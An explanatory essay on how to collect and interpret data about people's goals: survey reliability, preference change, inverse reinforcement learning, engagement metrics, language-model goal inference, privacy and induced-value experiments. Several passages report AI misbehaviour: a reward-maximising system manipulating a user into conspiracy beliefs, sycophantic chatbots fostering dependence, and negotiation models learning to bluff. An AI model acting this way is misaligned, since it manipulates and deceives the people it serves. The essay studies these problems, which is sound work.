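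Repeating questions would be a fairer test, but removing everyone whose answers change would still remove people who are truly torn. Suppose 40 of 100 nurses always choose pay, 30 always choose hours, and 30 choose each half the time. Without the last group, 57% of the remaining nurses would choose pay and 43% hours, with no sign that anyone found the choice hard. A model trained on such data would have no examples of ambivalence to learn from. Li and colleagues treat disagreement between people as information, and changes in one person's answers can be informative too.

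The kidney study suggests a better way to filter the data. People who contradict themselves on easy questions are probably careless, and a developer can reasonably drop them. But the developer should keep all the answers from people who answer easy questions consistently and contradict themselves only on hard ones.

### Using three rounds of answers to separate error from change

In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed how three rounds of answers, unlike two, can separate real change from random error. Valera sets out the method in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*. Random error weakens the correlation between any two rounds equally, however far apart they are. Change builds up over time, so it weakens the correlation between the first and last rounds most.

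Suppose 1,000 nurses rate the importance of better pay from 0 to 10 in January, in July and again the next January. The correlation is 0.6 between the first two rounds, 0.6 between the last two, and 0.5 between the first and third. Each of these equals the reliability of the ratings multiplied by the stability of the nurses' true views over that interval:

r₁₂ = reliability × s₁₂

r₂₃ = reliability × s₂₃

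r₁₃ = reliability × s₁₂ × s₂₃

Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third gives

reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃ = 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.72.

The stability over each half-year is therefore 0.6 / 0.72, or 0.83, and over the whole year it is 0.83 × 0.83, or about 0.69. If all three correlations had been 0.6, the reliability would be 0.6 and the stability 1, so error would explain all the inconsistency.

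The method requires three assumptions. First, the ratings must be equally reliable in every round, though a later version by Wiley and Wiley assumes only that the amount of error stays the same. Second, errors in different rounds must be unrelated, which fails if people remember their earlier answers. If memory raised the first two correlations from 0.6 to 0.65, the reliability would appear to be 0.85 and the yearly stability 0.59, so the ratings would look more accurate and the nurses more changeable than they are. Finally, a nurse's view in the third round may depend on her view in the second but not separately on her view in the first. That rules out, for example, nurses who drift away from an old goal and then tend to return to it.

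*Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* warns that even small violations of this last assumption can badly bias the results, and that estimates can vary widely from sample to sample. In Valera's data on 30 school students' attitudes to the environment, one stability estimate was 1.165, although a correlation can't exceed 1.

The stability figure describes a group and measures only whether people keep their places relative to one another. If every nurse came to care two points more about pay, the figure would still be 1. It also can't show why views changed. An answer formed on the spot from a passing mood counts as error, and a lasting change in someone's goals counts as change whether or not an AI system caused it.

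A related method finds little lasting change in answers to ordinary survey questions. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, examined 183 questions that Americans answered three times over about four years. The answers came from three separate groups of respondents and formed 536 sets. In 71% of these sets, the best explanation was that people had a fixed baseline and departed from it only temporarily. Lasting change fitted better in 16%, and the rest were unclear. Lasting change was more common in behaviors, such as going to church or to bars, than in attitudes to gender or civil liberties.

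A person's answers may vary around a fixed baseline even if they don't hold a firm opinion. *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes* points out that people may build a new answer each time from the same stock of considerations. In a dataset of goals, an average of several answers would then be a better guide than the latest one.

Four years may also be too short to see much change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) notes that longer studies do find changes in attitudes and values after major life transitions. Goals probably change more than attitudes, because people achieve some goals and give up others. The nurse may value family as much as ever but stop wanting a job near her mother once her mother has moved in with her.

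### Changes that people don't foresee

Some goals change in a predictable pattern as the moment to act approaches. Economists use the term present bias for the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and rewards. On Monday, the nurse may want to spend Friday evening studying for an exam. On Friday she wants to rest, and the following Monday she again wants to study on Friday. She would look erratic in a dataset that didn't record when she gave each answer.

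Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger tested this with real work in *Working over Time* (2015). Participants divided tedious tasks between two dates, once in advance and again when the first date arrived. The second time, they assigned about 9% less work to the first date than they had planned. They showed very little present bias when dividing money, perhaps because people don't have to spend money on the day they get it. More than half of them chose to make their earlier plan more binding when this cost nothing, which suggests that many thought their earlier choice was better.

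People may also underestimate how much they will change over longer periods. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some predicted how much their personality, values or tastes would change over the next ten years, and others reported how much theirs had changed over the last ten. People predicted less change than people ten years older reported. In one comparison, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 today to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

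The study compared different people and relied on memories of change that may be exaggerated. The gap between predicted and reported change could also appear without any illusion. Suppose the importance of pay to the nurse is certain to change by two points and is equally likely to rise or fall. Her best single prediction is that it will stay the same. A group of people like her would predict no change on average and later report a change of two points. This objection doesn't apply to the band prices, but those concern tastes in music. Either way, asking the nurse today how long her goal will last is a poor substitute for asking her again next year.

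### When an AI system changes what people want

An AI system that learns from people's preferences can also change those preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. It isn't obvious which request the assistant should follow. The problem gets worse if the assistant has learned that soothing Alice's worries about her health makes her more satisfied than encouraging her to eat well. She may end up content with a way of life that would have horrified her at the start.

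Developers usually train a system to maximise a total of the form Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), where R is the reward for taking action a in situation s at time t and ending up in the next situation. This assumes that a person would judge the same events the same way at any time. Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's state of mind, and let the system's actions change it. The reward becomes R_θ, and the developer has to decide whether to use the person's θ at each moment (θₜ), at the start (θ₀), or at the end.

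In their simplest example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob objects at first, so the system loses 100 points when it shows him conspiracy theories. Once converted, he likes them, and the system gains 100 points each time it shows him more. If the system maximises its total points, with each step scored by Bob's preferences at that time, it will convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. Scoring every step by his initial preferences would prevent this, but if Bob started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would act to keep him one.

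Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible answers to the question of whose preferences count, and find a fault in each.

| Whose preferences the system serves | Main fault |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It gains by making the person easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | It can lock in old goals, or leave the person miserable later |
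| Those the person would have had without the system | It gives up on helping people improve their goals, and can still influence them badly |
| The person's at each moment, with a ban on altering how they develop | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's now, looking only one step ahead | It can still influence people, for example with clickbait, and is less capable |
| One set that the developer considers correct | The developer has to decide what people should want |
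| All those the person could come to have, with none worse served than if the system did nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

These arguments use small invented examples in which the system knows exactly what people want and how its actions will change them. The examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF for language models resembles serving the preferences a person ends up with, because people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

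Experiments since then show that conversations with AI can change what people intend to do. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. A chatbot that tended to take the user's side left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. People also rated its replies as better and were more willing to use it again, so a developer who trained on those ratings would reward the chatbot for influencing users in this way. The researchers measured what people said they intended, not what they later did.

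Some of this influence lasts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues found that more than a third of the effect of a persuasive conversation remained a month later. The chatbots in that study were trying to change political opinions. An assistant that only suggests jobs may have a weaker effect, but it would affect a goal the person acts on every day. The person may not notice this influence, as suggested by the choice-blindness experiments in which people defended choices they had never made.

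### What to record

To help researchers tell these causes apart later, a dataset should record the date of each answer, how long the person had before acting on it, the exact wording and order of the options, and anything an AI system had recently suggested. It should also include some repeated questions and keep a person's old goals when they give new ones.

Repeating items is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, in another session if possible and otherwise with at least 20 other items in between. If five raters each judge 2,000 items at 50 cents per item, repeating 5% adds $250 to the $5,000 cost. Following people for months costs more because the collector has to keep in touch with them.

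For the nurse, the entries might look like this:

| Date | Question and what came before it | Importance of better pay (0–10) | Her explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | "How important is better pay in your next job?" | 8 | None requested |
| 17 March | The same question | 7 | None requested |
| 8 September | The same question, a week after an AI assistant showed her six part-time jobs | 4 | "My mother is ill, so hours matter more now" |

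The March answers suggest that a difference of one point means little. The fall in September is much larger, and she gives a good reason for it, but the assistant's suggestions came first and may have contributed. Her record alone can't show whether they did. If the developer withheld such suggestions from a random group of nurses and asked all the nurses the same question in September, the difference between the groups would show how much the assistant had changed people's goals on average.

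## Can goals be worked out from behaviour and records instead?

A collector who can't get honest answers from the nurse could watch what she does and look up what she stands to gain. Her behaviour is good evidence of which options she prefers, but inferring her goals from it requires an assumption about how well she pursues them. Records can show precisely what her incentives are, but not how much she cares about each one.

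### Working backwards from choices

Economists use revealed preference to infer a ranking from a person's choices. Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to whole sequences of actions. It starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward, a number for how good each action is, that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. As Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an engineer who only wants a machine to copy someone's behaviour can use any reward that produces good copies, but someone who wants to know what the person was trying to do needs the right one.

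People don't always pick the option they like best, so researchers usually assume only that they pick better options more often:

probability of choosing a = exp(b × R(a)) / Σ exp(b × R(a′))

R(a) is the reward for option a, and the sum covers all the available options a′. The number b measures how closely the person's choices follow her preferences. At b = 0 she chooses at random, and with a very large b she almost always picks the option with the highest reward. With two options and b fixed at 1, this is the formula developers use to train reward models in RLHF.

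Suppose the nurse often has to choose between a day shift and a night shift, and picks the day shift 73% of the time. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, which is e¹. The formula therefore gives

b × (R(day) − R(night)) ≈ 1.

We can work out only this product from her choices. The difference in reward could be 10 and b could be 0.1, which would mean she cares a lot about getting the day shift but chooses carelessly. Or the difference could be 0.1 and b could be 10, which would mean she hardly cares which shift she gets but chooses very precisely. Observing more choices between the same two shifts would only make the 73% estimate more exact.

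Data on other kinds of choices help more. If she picks her favourite ward over another 88% of the time, the product for wards is about 2. If b is the same for both kinds of choice, the ward matters twice as much to her as the time of day. The collector still can't tell whether she cares more about either one than another nurse does, because the other nurse may have a different b.

Decision times can help to separate the strength of a preference from the precision of the choice. People tend to decide faster when they have a stronger preference, and both *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) and *ResponseRank* (2025) use this in training reward models. In a standard psychological model, a person gathers evidence for each option until she has enough to decide. Her chance of picking the day shift depends on the strength of her preference multiplied by the amount of evidence she waits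 for, but her average decision time depends on that amount divided by the strength. If she picks the day shift 73% of the time, quick decisions imply a strong preference and little deliberation, while slow ones imply a weak preference and a lot of deliberation. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) cites earlier work showing that response times make preferences easier to identify than choices alone. The times are only useful, though, if she was deciding throughout.

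### One behaviour, opposite goals

The choice rule treats mistakes as random, but many are systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep working on it and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, as people often do. A program that allowed only for random mistakes couldn't infer this. One that attributed the missed deadline to a weakness for short-term pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night.

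In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann show how deep this problem goes. They describe a person as a reward plus a "planner", the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, and many combinations of reward and planner produce the same behaviour. Here are three that fit everything the nurse does:

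| Explanation | Her reward | Her planner |
|---|---|---|
| She is rational and has a goal | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest reward |
| She is perfectly irrational and has the opposite goal | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest reward |
| She has no goal | 0 for everything | Produces the same behaviour whatever the reward |

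All three correctly predict what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer can't rule any of them out. Every possible reward fits her behaviour if the observer pairs it with a suitable planner. This matters for a machine acting on her behalf because, whatever it does, she might have a goal for which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

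When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The three explanations in the table need little more than a description of the nurse's behaviour and a few extra lines of code. Even if someone found the correct explanation, reversing both her reward and her planner would give the opposite goal in a program of almost the same length. Simplicity therefore can't show whether she wants something or wants to avoid it.

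They also argue that the correct explanation is longer than the three odd ones because it has to describe her biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to reproduce such differences. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The proofs about the odd explanations rest on an assumption that is easier to accept, which is that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly.

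People can safely dismiss the idea that the nurse wants to be poor and keeps failing. They guess one another's goals every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that don't come from observation alone, such as that others mostly do things that serve their goals. A program with that assumption built in could rule out all three explanations in the table.

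It is harder to tell which explanation is right when both are believable. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one possible hand could beat hers, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and trust the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have decided from his confidence that he has the better hand. Calling makes sense in either case, given what she believes, but the two goals are opposite. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would probably show which goal she has, so a record of what a person believed when she acted can be as useful as observing another action.

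### Narrowing the possibilities

Psychology can supply some of the missing assumptions. A program that allows for present bias can interpret a skipped evening of study as a lapse rather than as a sign that the nurse has given up on her exam. A known bias can even make behaviour more informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards and a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her path doesn't show which one she wants more. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to head for the larger reward, so her path does show it.

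Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data. One of their methods starts with tasks with known rewards. It learns how the person plans in those tasks, then uses this to infer the reward in others. They tested their methods on simulated decision-makers moving around a grid, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or too cautious. Learning the planner sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias. But it required replacing an exact planning calculation with a neural network's approximation, which hurt performance more than learning the planner helped. Better networks might reduce that loss, but the method would still assume that people plan in the same way across similar tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption.

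Even a realistic account of someone's biases can fail if other assumptions are wrong. Skalse and Abate cite research showing that a mistake about which options the person had can sometimes cause catastrophic errors. If the nurse never saw the advertisement for a better-paid job, we can't tell from her failure to apply how much she wants money. Her behaviour may also change as she learns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier attempts to allow for human error assumed that people behave the same way over time. A new nurse may choose unpleasant wards for months because she doesn't yet know which ones she would like.

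The simplest remedy is often to ask people about their goals. In the experiments on choosing homes, people's reports of what mattered to them agreed closely with their choices. If the nurse says that she took the night shift for the money, her answer rules out many explanations that her timetable can't. Researchers can also check her answer against her behaviour. If she keeps taking night shifts after the extra pay ends, money was probably not her only reason.

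### When people click on things they don't want

Social media companies infer preferences from behaviour on a very large scale. A company may assume that people want to see more of whatever they click on, reply to or watch for longest. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped the host would take them away.

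In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. After each item, the impulsive side wants another with probability p, and if it does, the user carries on without thinking. Otherwise the considered side decides. It still wants more with probability q. Each item is worth v to the considered side until it has had enough and nothing after that, and the time spent on an item would be worth W elsewhere. If the user visits at all, the average results are

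items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first part of each formula covers the items that the considered side wants. The second part covers those that the user views on impulse afterwards. Suppose the nurse looks at short videos after work, with v = 2 and W = 1:

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
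| More worthwhile | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

A company that sees only how long she stays can't tell the second feed from the third, even though one is worth four times as much to her. If it keeps making the feed harder to stop watching, her visits will get longer until they are worth nothing to her, and then she will quit. In the model, this happens even though the company wants only to make her happy.

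Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered side's wishes as the person's real preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann say that observation can't supply this sort of assumption. The assumption seems right for crisps, but less obviously right for a nurse whose considered side always wants her to study and who sees her friends only on impulse.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of preference on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 users, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users rated each tweet and said whether they wanted to see others like it. From each user's roughly 20 tweets, the researchers then built a third feed of the ten that the user most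 wanted.

In this table, the middle column gives differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings vary.

| Measure | Engagement feed compared with most recent tweets | Stated-preference feed compared with engagement feed |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 | Lower |
| Political partisanship | +0.24 | Lower |
| Hostility to political opponents | +0.24 | Lower |
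| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 | Lower |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 | Higher |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. But when Milli and colleagues asked users what they wanted to see, tweets in the engagement feed scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological feed. Political tweets in the engagement feed scored 0.18 standard deviations lower. Users' behaviour therefore conflicted with their stated wishes mainly over political tweets.

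One drawback of ranking by stated preference was that it reduced hostility mostly by removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The researchers also had few tweets to choose from, about half of them from the engagement ranking. Some users may have been embarrassed to say that they enjoy angry tweets, in which case their answers would exaggerate the conflict between what they engage with and what they want. Nobody used the third feed, so the study can't show whether it would have left people happier with their time on Twitter.

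### What records can show

Records of incentives avoid some of these problems because nobody has to infer the incentives from behaviour such as clicks. A hospital's pay scheme shows what a nurse earns for a night shift. Financial disclosures show which companies an official owns shares in, and a researcher's declared conflicts of interest show who paid for her work.

A large public example is Open Payments, a US government database. Drug and medical device companies have to report what they pay doctors and, since 2021, nurse practitioners. The reports include many of the meals companies buy for them. Because the companies do the reporting, recipients can't leave out an embarrassing payment, as they could in a declaration they made themselves.

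The database doesn't show how much a payment matters to the person who gets it. Suppose a nurse practitioner receives $2,000 for giving talks about a drug that she often prescribes. The money may have influenced her, or the company may have invited her because she already thought highly of the drug. Another nurse practitioner might get the same amount and ignore it. A developer who entered "earn money from drug companies" as the goal of both would be recording an incentive as a goal.

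To find out how much weight someone gives an incentive, researchers need to see how the person's choices change when the incentive changes. Suppose the nurse accepts half of the extra weekend shifts she is offered, and 73% when the hospital adds $50 to the pay for each shift. Under the usual choice rule, the $50 raised b times the reward by about 1. If moving the shifts to a hospital 30 minutes closer has the same effect, then $50 is worth about as much to her as saving half an hour's travel. The unknown b cancels out if it is the same in both cases. But this calculation requires a list of the shifts she turned down, and a payroll file contains only those she worked.

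Financial markets offer more complete records of behaviour. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reconstructs people's trading decisions over time from blockchains, which are public ledgers of transactions, and tests whether AI models can predict each person's next decision. Models predicted better when given information about the person's past decisions, but the size of the improvement depended on how that information was presented. Even a correct prediction doesn't show what the person's goal was, because someone who buys an asset may expect its price to rise or may be protecting against a loss on something else.

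### How well language models guess goals

Language models have a lot of general knowledge about why people do things. In tests with a short list of possible goals, this helps them do much better than chance, though not always better than older methods. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave models part of a sequence of actions from planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages, with about 14 possible goals on average. They counted an answer as correct if the true goal was among those the model rated most likely.

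GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones, scored 47% after seeing a tenth of the actions and 79% after seeing them all. The older GPT-4o scored 44% after seeing a tenth, 32% to 38% as it saw more, and 45% after seeing them all. A conventional program that checked off each goal's required steps reached 99%, and GPT-OSS-20B, a small model with downloadable weights, reached 97%. The models differed widely in how well they used new evidence, and the most capable one was not the best at it.

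In *GUIDE* (2026), Yang, Yu and colleagues tested whether models could work out people's intentions from real computer use. They recorded the screens of 54 novices using programs such as Photoshop and Excel, and had them say aloud what they were thinking. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, used these comments to describe what each person was trying to do at that moment, and the researchers checked the descriptions. The researchers then gave eight models the recordings without sound and asked them to pick each person's intention from four options. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 71% of the time.

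A model could assist much better when it knew the person's intention. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to pick the kind of help a person needed, it scored 55% from the video alone, 62% when it also had a label for what the person was doing (such as exploring or debugging), and 83% when the researchers added the intention. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Some of the improvement may have come from wording shared by the descriptions of intentions and the correct answers.

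Combining people's actions with their words reveals their goals better than using either alone, and asking a question helps further. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a kitchen robot. A person might say "I want something sweet and healthy" and start fetching oats. The robot keeps updating a list of dishes the person might be making, which isn't limited to a fixed menu. When it is uncertain enough to justify an interruption, it asks the question that should narrow the list most. For example, asking whether the dish should be warm or chilled separates oatmeal from a parfait.

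In 967 simulated sessions, the robot's best guess was right for the following share of the time:

| What the robot used | Best guess correct |
|---|---|
| Actions only | 49.8% |
| An earlier method that used only dialogue | 56.7% |
| Actions and stated wishes, no questions | 57.5% |
| Actions and stated wishes, about two questions per session | 75.2% to 78.9% |

Adding the questions helped far more than combining the two kinds of evidence. But even without questions, the combined system had the right dish among its top three guesses 98% of the time, so a question usually had to distinguish between only a few dishes. The simulated cooks followed set recipes, made no mistakes and never changed their minds. Ghose and colleagues ran only three trials with real people.

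Long-term goals are the hardest to check. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called Tempo, which infers a person's life goals from a week of screenshots of their computer. It groups clicks into actions, actions into activities, and activities into a few lasting goals. It inferred that one participant was developing a game to establish a professional identity outside his degree.

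The 14 participants rated each goal from −3 to 3 for accuracy, and 80% of the goals got at least 1. Simpler versions of the system did about as well, at 79%. Participants also rated whether each set of goals reflected what mattered to them and not just what they had happened to do. The full system averaged only 0.57 on this, and a version without the step-by-step grouping averaged 0.07.

These ratings are weaker evidence than they look. Before the week began, participants had answered 12 questions about their lives, including their priorities in work, relationships and health, so the full system didn't have to infer everything from the screen. It sometimes relied too heavily on those answers, and one participant objected, "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer." People may also accept a flattering description of themselves that would suit almost anyone. A stricter test would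 also show each participant some goals that the system had inferred for other people, and count how many of those goals the participant accepted.

Sapkota and colleagues don't expect better models to remove all the ambiguity. Someone who looks up house prices and schools in another city may want a stable home for a growing family, or may want to leave a place where they no longer belong. Tempo therefore lets people rewrite, merge or delete its guesses, and it has to keep those changes afterwards. Other developers fill such gaps with more guesses. *Act2Intention* (2026), a benchmark for phone assistants, starts from real phone logs, infers a profile of each user, and generates further intentions and actions from real or invented profiles. A model's score on the generated part measures how well it agrees with the generator, and may not measure how well it understands people.

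### Inferring what someone declined to say

When the nurse leaves a survey question blank, she expects the collector not to learn the answer, but a system that reads her screen may work it out. If she looks up care homes near her mother and then searches for jobs in the same town, the system could infer why she is moving, even though she considers the reason private. It is not clear that she agreed to such inferences when she agreed to have her screen recorded, and she can't easily foresee what a week of screenshots will reveal.

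Tempo's users can pause it, exclude particular apps and websites, and delete individual screenshots. It automatically discards images that contain things like credit card numbers. Another filter tries to predict what the user would be unwilling to share, and might block a bank's login page if it has no record of the user sharing financial information. But this filter relies on the system's own inferences about the user, so the system has to study her to work out what she wants kept private. If she excludes an app, the system can still infer the same information from another one. And when the nurse texts her sister, the screenshots include the sister's messages, although the sister never agreed to take part.

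An assistant's behaviour could also reveal private information about its user. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test of whether an observer can reconstruct an assistant's private profile of its user from what the assistant does. If the nurse's assistant contacts only employers near her mother's home, each employer gets a clue about her reasons.

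European law already covers some inferences. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a Lithuanian law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of private interests online. The court ruled that publishing the name of an official's partner counts as processing sensitive data if the name could indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a guess about the nurse's health based on her searches would probably count as health data, even if she had never mentioned being ill.

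Wrong guesses can do harm as well. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 nurses plan to leave, and a system correctly classifies 90% of those who plan to leave and 90% of those who don't. It will flag 90 nurses who plan to leave and 90 who don't. A manager who withheld training from everyone flagged would be wrong about half of them.

Leaving out everyone who refuses to answer can badly distort the results, so collectors have a reason to want these guesses. One compromise is to use the guesses about individuals only to estimate how common a goal is in the whole group, and then delete them. The collector should still ask permission for this separately from permission to record. If someone declines to answer, her goal field should stay empty, with a note saying that she declined, so that nobody later fills it in with a guess.

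## What is gained and lost by giving people a goal and recording what they do?

A researcher who sets the goal beforehand doesn't have to guess it afterwards. For example, the researcher might ask the nurse to win as many points as possible in a bargaining game, then record that goal alongside what the nurse does. The recorded goal will be right even if the nurse is secretive or knows little about her own motives, as long as she really tries to maximize her points. But the record won't show what she wants outside the game.

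### Paying people to want something

Vernon Smith's *Experimental Economics: Induced Value Theory* (1976) explains how to give people a goal. To test a theory of how markets set prices, a researcher needs to know what the goods are worth to each buyer. In Smith's method, people trade otherwise worthless tokens, which the researcher promises to buy back at prices fixed in advance.

Suppose the researcher will pay the nurse $9 for her first token, $7 for her second and $4 for her third. If tokens cost $5 each, she should buy two, for a profit of $6. A third would lose her $1. In general, if the researcher pays R(q) for q tokens and each costs p, the result is worth

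U(R(q) − pq)

to her, where U is the value she puts on a sum of money. The researcher doesn't know U. But as long as she prefers more money to less, U is highest when the profit R(q) − pq is highest. She should therefore buy the same number of tokens whether she is saving for a flat or paying for her mother's care. (If the profit depends on chance, her attitude to risk matters too.)

Paying a participant to pursue an assigned goal works because her own reasons for wanting money don't affect her choice, so researchers can't learn those reasons from what she chooses.

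Smith's main assumption was that people choose whichever of two otherwise identical options pays more. In a 1982 paper he added further conditions. What participants earn must depend on what they do, in a way they understand. The money must matter more to them than anything else about the session, such as effort or boredom. Each person should know only her own payoffs, because people who can see what others earn may start to care about fairness.

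The ultimatum game shows what can happen without that last condition. One person proposes how to split a sum such as $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept $1, but people reject offers below a fifth of the total about half the time. A researcher who labelled every player as trying to earn as much as possible would be wrong about many of them.

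### Negotiations with private values

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis, Denis Yarats and colleagues had pairs of Mechanical Turk workers divide a handful of books, hats and balls by exchanging messages. They assigned each worker a private list of what the items were worth, adding up to 10 points, and a pair that couldn't agree scored nothing. The dataset contains 5,808 conversations, each with both workers' lists and the final division.

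Workers earned 15 cents per conversation, plus 5 cents for the highest possible score. The bonus was a weak incentive, since a worker who held out three more minutes to get it would earn $1 an hour for that time. Some workers probably cared more about finishing than about points, in which case the list doesn't give their main goal.

*CaSiNo* (2021), by Kushal Chawla and colleagues, paid more per point. In its 1,030 negotiations, people play campers dividing packages of food, water and firewood. The researchers randomly chose which item mattered most to each player. Each package of that item was worth 5 points, and the other two items were worth 4 and 3. Players received $2 plus about 8 cents a point, so a player who got everything would earn an extra $3. The researchers also recorded players' personality scores, how satisfied they were with the deal and how much they liked the other player.

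CaSiNo's players came up with their own reasons for needing each item. A player with water as her top priority might say that she is bringing a dog. She would really be trying to get the water, but the dog would be a made-up reason, since she wants the water because a random draw made it valuable in the game. These conversations could teach a model how people argue for what they want, but they are poor evidence of why people want things.

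### How hidden values expose a bluff

Suppose the nurse plays the game from *Deal or No Deal?* with these values:

| Items | Worth to the nurse | Worth to the other player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 book | 0 | 4 |
| 2 hats | 2 each | 3 each |
| 3 balls | 2 each | 0 |

She starts by asking for the book and the balls. The other player needs the book and refuses. She says she had really hoped for it, but will give it up in return for both hats. The other player agrees, since 4 points for the book is better than nothing.

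The nurse scores 10 by pretending to want the book, and the other player scores 4. If they had shared the hats, she would have scored 8 and the other player 7.

Someone who read only the messages would think the nurse wanted the book and had generously compromised, but her list shows that the book was worth nothing to her. With thousands of such conversations, researchers can measure how often a human annotator or a model mistakes a bluff for a real goal. They can't do this with the hospital's staff survey, because they have no list of what each nurse really wants.

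A developer who trains a model on these conversations may also teach it to bluff. Lewis and colleagues first trained models to imitate the human players, then rewarded them for winning points. Some of these models feigned interest in an item worthless to them so that they could later concede it.

The list can't show whether the nurse bluffed deliberately or misread her values. Denis Peskov, Benny Cheng and colleagues recorded intentions directly in *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020). They studied Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete to control Europe. Players need allies to win, but nothing forces them to keep their promises. Senders marked each message as true or as a lie, and recipients separately marked whether it seemed true. Senders marked about 5% of the dataset's 17,289 messages as lies.

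These labels are still self-reports, but the senders had little reason to hide a lie from the researchers. They also marked each message as they sent it, so they didn't have to remember their intentions later. Because the researchers recruited from the Diplomacy community, many players probably wanted to win for their own satisfaction.

We can't infer much from the 5% figure about lying outside the game. Diplomacy players expect one another to lie, and an obvious lie can lose them an ally they need. The nurse isn't trying to beat an opponent, and she has different reasons for being cautious with her employer.

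### Acting out a goal

WAGIBench, a smart-glasses benchmark that Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues published in October 2025, uses instructions instead of payoffs. The 348 participants earned $50 an hour, with no reward for achieving the goal in the script. By Smith's standard, the hourly pay gave them a reason to follow the instructions but not to want the goal.

The researchers started from popular phone apps and common places, such as kitchens and gyms, and thought of situations where an app would help. The goals are therefore all things a device could do in one step, and about two-thirds of them are searches. Participants could choose some details, such as which item to recycle. To protect participants' privacy, the researchers had language models invent the calendars, messages and notes that went with each video.

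Of the 264 hours of footage they collected, 155 passed a quality review, and only 29 remained after they removed the off-script parts. These cuts make the labels more trustworthy but also remove much of what an assistant would have to ignore in ordinary life, such as someone getting distracted halfway through a task.

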